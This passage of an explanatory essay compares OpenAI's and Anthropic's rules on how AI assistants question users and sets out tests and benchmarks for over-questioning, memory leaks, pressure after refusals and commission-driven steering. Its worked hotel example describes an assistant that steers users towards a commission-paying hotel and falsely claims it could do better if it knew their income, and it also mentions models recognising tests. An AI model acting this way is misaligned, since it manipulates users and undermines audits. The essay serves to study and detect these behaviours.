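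OpenAI also points out that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, which includes the memory feature. So the Spec can keep the pregnancy out of a message to colleagues, but it doesn't determine how long OpenAI stores the record of it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

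Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Under the constitution, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask for clarification when they are genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, it should look for ways to ask the user questions without stopping work. One of the constitution's general tests is what a conscientious professional would do in Claude's position, so the comparison with doctors and lawyers applies directly.

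Under the constitution, operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. Whatever an operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with and refuse to manipulate them or help collect their data illegally. Anthropic accepts users' reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. As a test for manipulation, it says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. An assistant would fail that test if it asked about a user's income and had to hide the real reason.

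| | OpenAI | Anthropic | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | Ask, or state the assumption, when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive to get wrong | Ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, preferably without stopping work | How many questions are too many |
| Depth | Weigh the benefit of using personal context against its risks | Handle information as a conscientious professional would | Which personal facts a given task justifies asking for |
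| Purpose | Optimise for the user's benefit, not OpenAI's revenue | Never let an operator turn Claude against users | How the model can tell what an operator wants an answer for |

Neither company sets a number, and a fixed number would suit few tasks. The gap in the last row is more serious, because an assistant that can't see what happens to an answer can't be sure it is acting loyally by asking for it.

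### Easy examples and harder ones

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. OpenAI had written in March that its examples often use a hard prompt near an important decision boundary.

The two examples above support Mowshowitz. Hardly anyone would want an assistant to announce her pregnancy to colleagues, or to send money to an unfamiliar account without checking. Small changes make both cases harder. Suppose the colleagues are planning a spa day and the user asks the assistant to book places for the whole group, including her. The assistant could ask whether she wants to join the sauna session, but if her colleagues can read the chat, the question may reveal her pregnancy. Or suppose the electricity bill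 comes from the usual account but is 15% higher than last month. Asking about every such bill would soon annoy the user, but an agent that never asks may keep paying too much all winter because of a faulty meter.

Easy examples show which consideration a rule is about, but the rules for questioning matter most when the operator's wishes, the user's privacy and the user's safety conflict.

### A shop assistant told to find out what customers earn

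A furniture shop deploys an assistant with the instruction "Find out what each customer earns." A customer asks for a sofa.

OpenAI's rules let the shop direct its own application. Cornelißen notes that preferences inferred from context never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank, so a customer's apparent reluctance to discuss money in earlier chats wouldn't cancel the shop's instruction. Mowshowitz reports that the description of the rules nobody can override now emphasises exposing private information and breaking the law. Asking customers about their own income doesn't necessarily do either. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should follow an operator's instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one, and be more careful when the instruction could do more harm.

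The shop might have any of several reasons:

- **Credit.** The customer wants to pay in instalments, and the lender has to check that they can afford it. The question is necessary, and the assistant can say why it is asking.
- **Recommendations.** The shop wants to suggest sofas the customer can afford. As with the hotel, it could ask about a budget instead.
- **Pricing.** The shop charges €900 for a sofa, or €1,100 if the customer earns over €60,000. An honest answer then costs a high earner €200.

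EU law requires sellers to tell consumers when an automated system has personalised a price, but a customer who learns this at the checkout has already answered the assistant's questions.

The instruction is the same in all three cases, and the assistant may have no other information. It could first ask how much the customer wants to spend. If the customer chooses to pay in instalments, it could then explain that the lender needs to know their income, and ask for it. If the assistant can't truthfully give a reason for asking about income, it shouldn't ask, or estimate it from the delivery address.

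Customers may expect more loyalty from a shop's AI assistant than from a human salesperson. They know that a salesperson is there to sell, but many of them use the assistant's underlying model at home as something close to a private adviser. The shop might object that a human salesperson would do as they were told, but this difference in expectations weakens the comparison.

### A traveller with a numb arm

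A user writes, "Get me on the first flight home from Lisbon. My left arm's suddenly gone numb, so I'll need help with my bag." An assistant can book the flight without asking about the arm, but sudden numbness in an arm can be a sign of a stroke, and a good travel agent would say so.

Anthropic's constitution is fairly clear that Claude should point users to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever the operator has told it. OpenAI's rules have a similar effect through what the company calls "care", which includes attending to people's circumstances and following relevant professional norms.

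Under Li, Lin and colleagues' rule, an assistant doesn't need to ask a question if one action suits every possible answer. Here the user should call 112 now, and asking about their medical history first would only cause delay. If the user replies that it is a trapped nerve their doctor already knows about, the assistant can mention the warning signs once and book the flight. Refusing to book until the user saw a doctor would replace their judgement with its own.

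Questioning is different when the right response depends on the answer. Suppose the user writes, "Just a one-way ticket. Nobody's going to miss me." They may be joking sourly about leaving a job, or they may be thinking of suicide. Clinicians are trained to ask about suicide directly. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014 and found none in which asking had significantly increased suicidal thoughts. So the worry that a question might create the wish it asks about has little support here.

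The arithmetic also supports asking, even if most such remarks are jokes. Suppose 1,000 people write something like this, and one careful question lowers each person's utility by one point. If the question leads to help for only two of them, asking is worthwhile as long as each of those two gains more than 500 points. On the same scale, booking the wrong hotel was a loss of six points.

This is about as personal as a question can be, and it has nothing to do with the flight. A question must therefore count as necessary if either the requested task or the user's interests call for it. An operator could abuse that wider standard by having its assistant ask everyone about their mood "for their own good". The question is justified here because the user said something specific and worrying. The assistant should use the answer only to help them, so "User has suicidal thoughts" doesn't belong in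 a profile that the operator consults on the next booking.

### A user who may be a child

A user asks for a hotel with a water slide and adds, "It's my birthday and Mum said I can choose." The user could be a child or an adult.

OpenAI's Under-18 Principles add safeguards for younger users, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update that clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be adults. In its constitution, the company tells Claude to adjust its behaviour if there are signs that it is talking to a minor, but not to make unfounded assumptions from inconclusive evidence.

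These rules cover how the model should treat a user who seems to be a child. They don't specify how much it should do to find out, and every method has a drawback. Asking for a birth date collects personal data, possibly from a child. Since January 2026, OpenAI has also estimated ChatGPT users' ages from signals such as the times of day when they are active, which counts as profiling under the GDPR. Adults wrongly classed as minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

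If 50 of every 1,000 users are children, an age estimate that catches 90% of the children and misclassifies 4% of the adults will flag 45 children and 38 adults. Those adults, nearly half of the people flagged, would then have to hand over a document or put up with restrictions meant for children.

For most requests, the assistant doesn't need to know the user's age. It can recommend a hotel with a water slide to anyone. If age does matter, it can ask for as little as possible. The answer to "Are you 18 or over?" reveals at most one bit of information. A full birth date could reveal almost 15 bits if all dates in an 80-year span were equally likely, and it would also help identify the person. When it is time to pay, the assistant can involve an adult without recording anyone's age by asking, "Is there a grown-up who can finish the booking with you?"

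The law can give operators a reason to avoid even these questions. In the United States, a general-audience service usually needs parental consent to collect a child's personal data only if it actually knows the child is under 13. An operator whose assistant never asks about age can more easily say it didn't know, and keep storing the child's conversations like anyone else's.

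## How to test whether questioning has gone too far

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules on how their models should question people. To check whether an assistant follows them, a tester has to change one thing at a time, such as the user's answer or which hotel pays a commission, and see what else changes. Reading the assistant's conversations isn't enough, because a tester can't tell from a question's wording whether the assistant needed the answer or what the operator did with it.

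### Six questions about a hotel

Suppose a travel company's assistant is helping someone find a room in Lisbon for three nights. It asks six questions:

1. "What is the most you'd like to pay per night?" The user answers €120.
2. "Do you need step-free access?" The user does, because of a broken ankle.
3. "Which matters more, a quiet room or a central one?" The user prefers quiet.
4. "What do you earn?" The user would rather not say.
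5. "I could do much better for you if I knew your income. Roughly what is it?" The user declines again.
6. "Wouldn't you love to wake up to the river?" The user says yes and books a river room for €118.

Without the sixth question, the assistant would have booked a quiet courtyard room for €95. The user doesn't know that the riverside hotel pays the company a commission. The test results for this conversation are invented, but the same reasoning would apply to real ones.

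### Changing the answer

A tester can find out whether the assistant needed an answer by rerunning the task with that answer changed or removed and everything else the same. A language model can produce different results from the same input, so each version needs perhaps 20 runs. For example, if the assistant, without the river question, books the courtyard room in 18 of 20 runs when the budget is €120 but in only 3 of 20 when the user gives no budget, then it needed the budget.

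The user never stated an income, so the tester tries two. The assistant books the courtyard room in 18 runs when the income is €25,000 and in 17 when it is €90,000. A difference of one run could easily be chance, so nothing suggests that the assistant needed to know the user's income.

If an answer does matter, the next step is to look for a less revealing question that works as well. Asking whether the user wants to stay under €125 lets the assistant find the same room as asking for a maximum, and reveals less to the company about how far it could raise the price. The question about step-free access is already less revealing than "Do you have a disability?"

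Two questions can each look unnecessary because they duplicate each other. If the assistant had asked for both a nightly budget and a total for the trip, removing either answer alone would not change the result, but removing both would. The tester should drop the question that reveals more about the user and rerun the test.

The tester has to compare how well each result serves the user, because an answer can change the result without improving it. If the assistant offered the courtyard room to the low earner at €95 and to the high earner at €110, the answer about income would matter only because it let the company charge more.

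This test detects questions that don't help with the task. It would wrongly fail a question that protects the user, such as asking about suicide after a worrying remark, or one whose answer will help only on later trips. It also passes the river question, because the user's "yes" changes the booking.

Li, Lin and colleagues built the benchmark that comes closest to this test. They paired problems so that the same missing preference matters in one and makes no difference in the other. GPT-6-Astra made the right decision in 93% of individual problems but got all six problems in a related group right only 65% of the time. A few spot checks can therefore make an assistant look more reliable than it is.

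*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured the opposite fault, asking too little. It tested 25 models on six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, with 500 simulated requests for each behaviour. A judging model, o3, started each reply at ten points and deducted points for faults, such as four for questions that missed the most critical missing information. The average score for clarifying questions was 24.2%, but the newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. When 468 people rated some of the replies, o3 agreed with their average rating more closely than individual raters did.

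Every request in this part of *HumanAgencyBench* lacks crucial information, so a model that asks needless questions about complete requests could still score well. The benchmark also covers only single replies, so it can't detect an assistant that asks a reasonable first question and then unreasonable ones in later replies.

### Planting a fact

An assistant may need an answer and still bring it up later where it doesn't belong. To test for this, plant a fact in one task and look for it in others:

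1. Mention the fact in the course of a task, without asking the assistant to remember it. An unusual detail works best, because the assistant is unlikely to guess it.
2. Start new conversations about unrelated tasks, and repeat each several times.
3. Give the same tasks to an account that never received the fact.
4. Include a task where the fact would help, in case the assistant is simply ignoring its memory.
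5. Delete the chats and memory, wait a few days and try again.

In the example, the tester mentions the broken ankle while booking and later asks for a cover letter for an accounting job. The draft fails if it mentions limited mobility.

Participants in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) accepted an assistant bringing up an earlier disclosure if it was relevant to the current task, and more readily if the assistant said where the information came from. By those standards, an assistant could suggest a step-free restaurant "because you asked for step-free access in Lisbon".

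A single test in which a model doesn't reveal a fact is weak evidence that it never will, because it may reveal the fact only occasionally. If it does so with probability *p* on each try, the chance of catching it at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a leak happens 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Rare leaks also add up for the user. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, gave models invented profiles with an average of 147 facts each and had them write messages to people such as landlords and loan officers. GPT-5 wrongly revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it did each task five times, this rose to 25.1%. The test covers only clear violations, because the researchers counted a fact only if a model gave the same answer about sharing it when playing three people with different attitudes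 to privacy. Other researchers may struggle to repeat the test, since *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that much of the published data lacks the labels for whether a fact should be shared.

*CIMemories* is a benchmark that applies Nissenbaum's test of contextual integrity. *Capable but Careless* (2026) lists five such benchmarks for language models, and *CIMemories* is the only one about persistent memory. Most benchmarks clear the model's context between tasks, and *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that they therefore cannot detect information carried from one task to the next.

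*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 requests, each accompanied by some unrelated memories. A model failed if an irrelevant memory clearly influenced at least one of three replies. The median failure rate was 53%. When the researchers swapped in memories from other requests, models failed between half and a twelfth as often, so most failures depended on the particular memories. Another 100 requests tested whether models used relevant memories.

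| Model | Let an irrelevant memory influence a reply | Failed to make full use of relevant memories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 91% | 12% |

GPT-4o looks discreet in the first column, but it also failed to use relevant memories more than half the time. The researchers searched for requests likely to cause failures, so the percentages don't estimate how often leaks happen in everyday use.

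Both benchmarks put the memories directly into the model's instructions, so they can't show what a product stores. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested what the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika store. They invented two people, gave each about 83 personal attributes with unusual values, and mentioned these during ordinary tasks. They then deleted the chats, kept the memory and asked about each attribute directly. On average, the share of attributes the assistants disclosed was 21 percentage points higher than the share users could see on a memory page. ChatGPT disclosed 71% of the attributes but displayed only 40%, while Claude disclosed no more than it displayed.

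The researchers also deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 26.7% of its replies, compared with 35.0% with its memory intact, and Claude did so in 0.6%. This makes the gap between disclosed and displayed facts harder to interpret, because some of the undisplayed facts may have come from deleted chats that the system could still access. Asking "Do you remember my income?" also tests only whether an assistant has stored a fact, not whether it would bring it up unprompted.

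A test that plants one fact misses conclusions that an assistant draws from several. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another. A later conversation includes a public directory entry showing that the code stands for counselling at a particular clinic. None of these facts is sensitive alone, but together they reveal when and where the user is having counselling. The researchers built 288 such cases, gave one small model memories from six memory systems and set it ordinary tasks that didn't require the secret. In 6–14% of cases, depending on the memory system, the model stated the full secret in at least two of three attempts.

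None of these methods can detect a company using a user's answer to choose advertisements or set prices, because that use never appears in the assistant's replies.

### Refusing to answer

To test for pressure, the tester compares three versions of the same task: one where the user answers, one where the user refuses, and one where the assistant never asks. Reviewers rate the help in each version out of 10 without knowing which is which. Suppose the scores are 8.1 when the user states an income, 8.0 when the assistant never asks, and 5.5 when the user refuses. Not knowing the income can explain only 0.1 points of the 2.6-point drop after a refusal, and the other 2.5 points are a penalty for refusing.

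The tester should also count how often the assistant asks again after a refusal. In the example, the assistant asks again once and says it could do "much better" if it knew the user's income, but the result of the first test contradicts that claim.

This test cannot detect pressure so effective that hardly anyone refuses, as with the sympathetic chatbots in the trial by Zhan and colleagues. To detect it, the tester can tell a random half of users why the assistant is asking. One half sees only "What do you earn?" The other half also sees the true reason, for example "We use this to decide which offers to send you." If 80% of the first group and 35% of the second answer, more than half of those who answered in the first group would not have done so if they had known the reason.

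Any explanation might make people more cautious, so the tester should also explain a question the task needs, such as the one about the budget. If that explanation hardly affects how many people answer, then it was the reason for the income question that put them off. An outsider may be unable to run this test because only the operator knows the true reason.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues provide a useful design for a trial with real users. They fixed the points in a trip-planning conversation where the assistant would try to manipulate the user, and had GPT-4o tailor the wording to each person. They put ordinary choices in between so that participants wouldn't expect a trick every time. Human coders then checked 150 random turns to see whether the planned manipulations had appeared. A tester could plant unnecessary questions in the same way and see what happens when people refuse to answer.

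*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative or harmful behaviour, and used other models to judge the replies. On average, 48% of replies showed the behaviour the prompt was meant to provoke. The figure was 77% for "user retention", which mostly meant encouraging a false sense of friendship. The newest models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old. *DarkBench* also couldn't test the private instructions that companies give their chatbots, where an operator would tell an assistant to keep asking questions.

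Counting manipulative phrases can't replace measuring their effect on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. How often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

### Moving the commission

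To test for divided loyalty, the tester runs many conversations with the same hotels and the same user, changing only which hotel pays the commission. Suppose the assistant asks about river views in 70 of 100 conversations when the riverside hotel pays it. When a hotel with a garden pays it instead, the assistant asks about river views in 15 of 100 and starts asking about gardens. Since nothing else changed, the commission explains the difference.

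Moving the commission is better than adding one, because just mentioning a commission might make an assistant sound more like a salesperson. The tester should compare the bookings as well as the questions, since an assistant could ask the same questions and use the answers differently. The test would still miss an assistant that has learned to favour expensive rooms regardless of who pays a commission.

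Liu (2026) built a version of this test for travel assistants in *TourMart*. A model wrote a sales message for a holiday knowing that the company earned a commission. A second model, playing the traveller, read either that message or a plain list of facts about the same holiday, and a formula turned its impressions into a decision to accept or decline. In 143 pairs, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points with one traveller model and 3.5 with another. The second result was not statistically significant, but a larger run of 270 pairs found a significant rise of 3.0 points.

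Liu suggests that a company could report this as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions. That would be misleading, because the test used only cases near the point where a traveller might change their mind. The sales message also differed from the list of facts in tone, so some of the effect may come from persuasive writing rather than the commission.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) avoided one of these problems in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They had 2,012 people pick an e-book from a large catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. They chose the sponsored titles at random, so the quality of those titles couldn't explain why people picked them.

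| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people | 61.2% |
| Same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide it | 40.7% |

The researchers told the chatbots to persuade people, so the experiment measures what models can do when a company wants them to persuade, not what they do by default. It also shows that asking users whether an assistant steered them is a weak test. Only 22% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, and only 15% did when it hid its aim.

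Both studies looked at recommendations. A test of questioning would use the same design but count what the assistant asks.

### Questioning some people and not others

Researchers can test whether questions change what people choose by assigning users at random to three groups. One group answers the questions in the usual order, another answers them in a different order, and the third answers none. Everyone then chooses from the same list of rooms, and some weeks later chooses again from a new list, without the assistant.

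People who aren't questioned must see the same facts as those who are, or the test will confuse the effect of the questions with the effect of the information. To avoid this, Akbulut and colleagues gave their comparison group cards that favoured one side of the issue, as the chatbot did. It also helps to ask two groups the same questions in different orders. If the groups choose differently, the order alone has influenced them.

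The later choice shows whether the effect lasts. If people who answered the river question still choose river rooms a month later, the question may have changed what they want. If they don't, it probably just drew their attention to the river for a few minutes. The later choice should come before the trip, because enjoying a river room could also make someone want another.

The test detects average influence, but the tester also needs the commission test to show whether that influence serves the company. The test misses shifts that cancel out unless the tester asks people beforehand what they want. Asking could affect their later answers, so *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an experiment with chatbots that had hidden aims, put unrelated questions at the start to make that less likely. A tester can also ask only half of each group beforehand and check whether that half behaves differently.

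*HumanAgencyBench* includes a rough substitute that needs no human participants. Simulated users stated an odd value, such as a passion for palindromes, and had to choose between it and something conventional, like money. Models scored well if they respected the value and badly if they nudged the user towards the conventional option. The average score was 42.1%. Anthropic's models scored lowest, at 25.1%, although they had the best overall results across the benchmark's six behaviours. The test measures whether a model tries to influence users' values, but not whether real users would change their minds.

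### How many people it takes

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Researchers often aim for 80% and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares choosing an option in two groups, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the 5% and 80% standards.

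Suppose half of all users would choose the quiet room without any questions, and asking "Which matters more, a quiet room or a central one?" raises this to 55%. Then

*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

With three groups, that makes 4,680 people. If 30% of participants don't return for the second choice, the tester has to start with nearly 6,700. Detecting an effect half as large, 2.5 points, would take roughly four times as many people.

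With 30 people per group and shares near 50%, the smallest gap the study could reliably detect is

√(7.84 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.36

or about 36 percentage points. A study of this size would miss a question that changed a quarter of users' choices about half the time. The groups that answered GPT-4's questions in 2023 were no larger than this.

Detecting large effects takes far fewer people. If the river question raises the share choosing a river room from 30% to 50%, 90 people per group are enough. About 15 per group would be enough to detect the fall from 80% to 35% in the share of people willing to state their income.

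Zhan and colleagues planned their trial with a similar calculation. They chose to ignore small effects and aimed for 95% power to detect medium ones, which required at least 39 people for each of their 12 chatbots.

Testers can also get more from each person by pooling many choices. One choice is a noisy measure of what someone wants, because they might have chosen differently for some trivial reason. Averaging 20 choices removes much of that noise. How much depends on *r*, the correlation between one person's choices. With *m* choices each, the number of people needed shrinks to

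(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) / *m*

of the original number. With 20 choices and a correlation of 0.1, that is 0.145, so about 226 people per group can replace 1,560. If the correlation is 0.5, the tester still needs about 820, because each further choice mostly repeats what the earlier ones showed. Even with 20 choices and the lower correlation, 30 people per group would reveal only gaps of about 14 points.

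Pooling the choices works only if the questions push them all in the same direction. If the questions move people towards quiet rooms and away from river rooms, the two effects may cancel out in the average. The tester should therefore decide beforehand which option in each choice would count as evidence of influence.

Researchers need fewer participants if they compare each person's decisions under different conditions, because differences between people then matter much less. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), each participant made ten decisions in random order, some without a chatbot, some with an ordinary one and some with a more flattering one. This design is riskier for testing an assistant's questions, because someone asked about noise in one task may keep thinking about noise in the next.

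### The verdicts

Here are the results for the six questions, with a verdict on each.

| Question | What the tests found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Maximum price | The answer decides the room, but "under €125" works as well | Keep, but ask for a range |
| 2. Step-free access | The answer rules out unsuitable hotels, but the ankle turned up in a job application | Keep the question and fix the memory |
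| 3. Quiet or central | The answer decides the room; asking moved 5% of users towards quiet, which earns the company nothing extra | Keep, and vary which option comes first |
| 4. Income | The answer changes nothing, and most people who gave it would not have if they had known the reason | Drop |
| 5. Income again | Refusing made the help 2.5 points worse, and the claim about better results was false | Drop, and stop penalising refusals |
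| 6. River view | The question follows the commission and moves 20% of users to the hotel that pays it | Replace |

The quiet-or-central question influences people, but not to the company's benefit, and the assistant needs the answer to choose well. The river question needs replacing because the company, not the user, determines when the assistant asks it. The assistant could instead show the river room at €118 beside the courtyard room at €95 and mention the commission.

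The question about step-free access shows why each test should give a separate result. It is the only one of the six questions about the user's body, and a rule against sensitive questions would remove it but keep the river question.

These results apply only to the version of the assistant that was tested. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), seemingly harmless further training can make a model worse at keeping private facts out of places they don't belong. One model trained to be more helpful began sharing details such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Operators should therefore repeat the tests whenever they change the model, the instructions or the memory system.

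### Simulated users and models that recognise a test

Most of these tests require hundreds of conversations, so testers often have a language model play the user. This works fairly well for tests that change an answer, plant a fact or move a commission, because they measure what the assistant does. It works badly for tests of steering, which depend on whether a person changes their mind. If a simulated traveller says it now wants a river view, that shows only how the model playing the traveller behaves.

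Testers can at least choose the simulator carefully. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) chose Claude Sonnet 5 after five experts rated conversations by six candidate models for realism, without knowing which model was which. But a simulated user can seem realistic and still be far more patient than a real person. The conversations also had at most six turns, so in the hotel example, such a test would end just as the assistant asked about the river.

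Short tests are less of a problem for memory. Pulipaka and colleagues placed 150 of their requests at the end of longer conversations and found about the same failure rates as with single requests. Testing for pressure may require longer conversations, because an assistant can ask again only after the user has refused.

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts of tests and real conversations, and the best models told them apart far better than chance, though not as well as people did. The methods described here can make tests easier to recognise. For example, a test user with an implausible set of unusual facts helps rule out lucky guesses, but looks unlike most real users.

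Testers can reduce the problem by basing tasks on real conversations and running them alongside ordinary traffic. An operator can compare test results with its own logs. If the assistant repeats the income question after 2% of refusals in the test but 20% of refusals by customers, the test doesn't reflect how the assistant treats customers.

### What outsiders can see

Few outsiders could make that comparison, because operators control the logs, the assistant's instructions, its full memory and the commissions. Jarin and colleagues had to write software that typed into each product's website, since the companies' interfaces for programmers don't include long-term memory. Collecting the data took about 400 hours over two months. They left out Grok because its defences against bots blocked the software, and Mistral's chatbot because it allowed only about 25 free messages a day. Meta AI and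 Perplexity dropped their long-term memory features during the study.

Data donation partly solves this, because the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their data, which they can pass on to researchers. Dash and colleagues used this method to study ChatGPT, recruiting people who had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The files included every message, when the user sent it and which model replied, so the researchers could trace each memory entry back to the message that triggered it. Someone studying questions could use the same files to find each personal question, see whether the user answered and check whether the answer affected what came next.

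Donated conversations also come from real use, so the model's behaviour was not affected by cues that it was being tested. But donors are not typical users. In the study by Dash and colleagues, 73% of donors were men and two thirds were under 35. People with the most sensitive conversations may also be the least willing to share them.

Donated files also contain only what the company includes, and ChatGPT's no longer contain memory entries. Transcripts omit the operator's instructions and commissions too, so a donated copy of the hotel conversation would contain the river question but not why the assistant asked it. To run the commission test on a live assistant, an auditor needs the operator's cooperation or a regulator's power to demand it.
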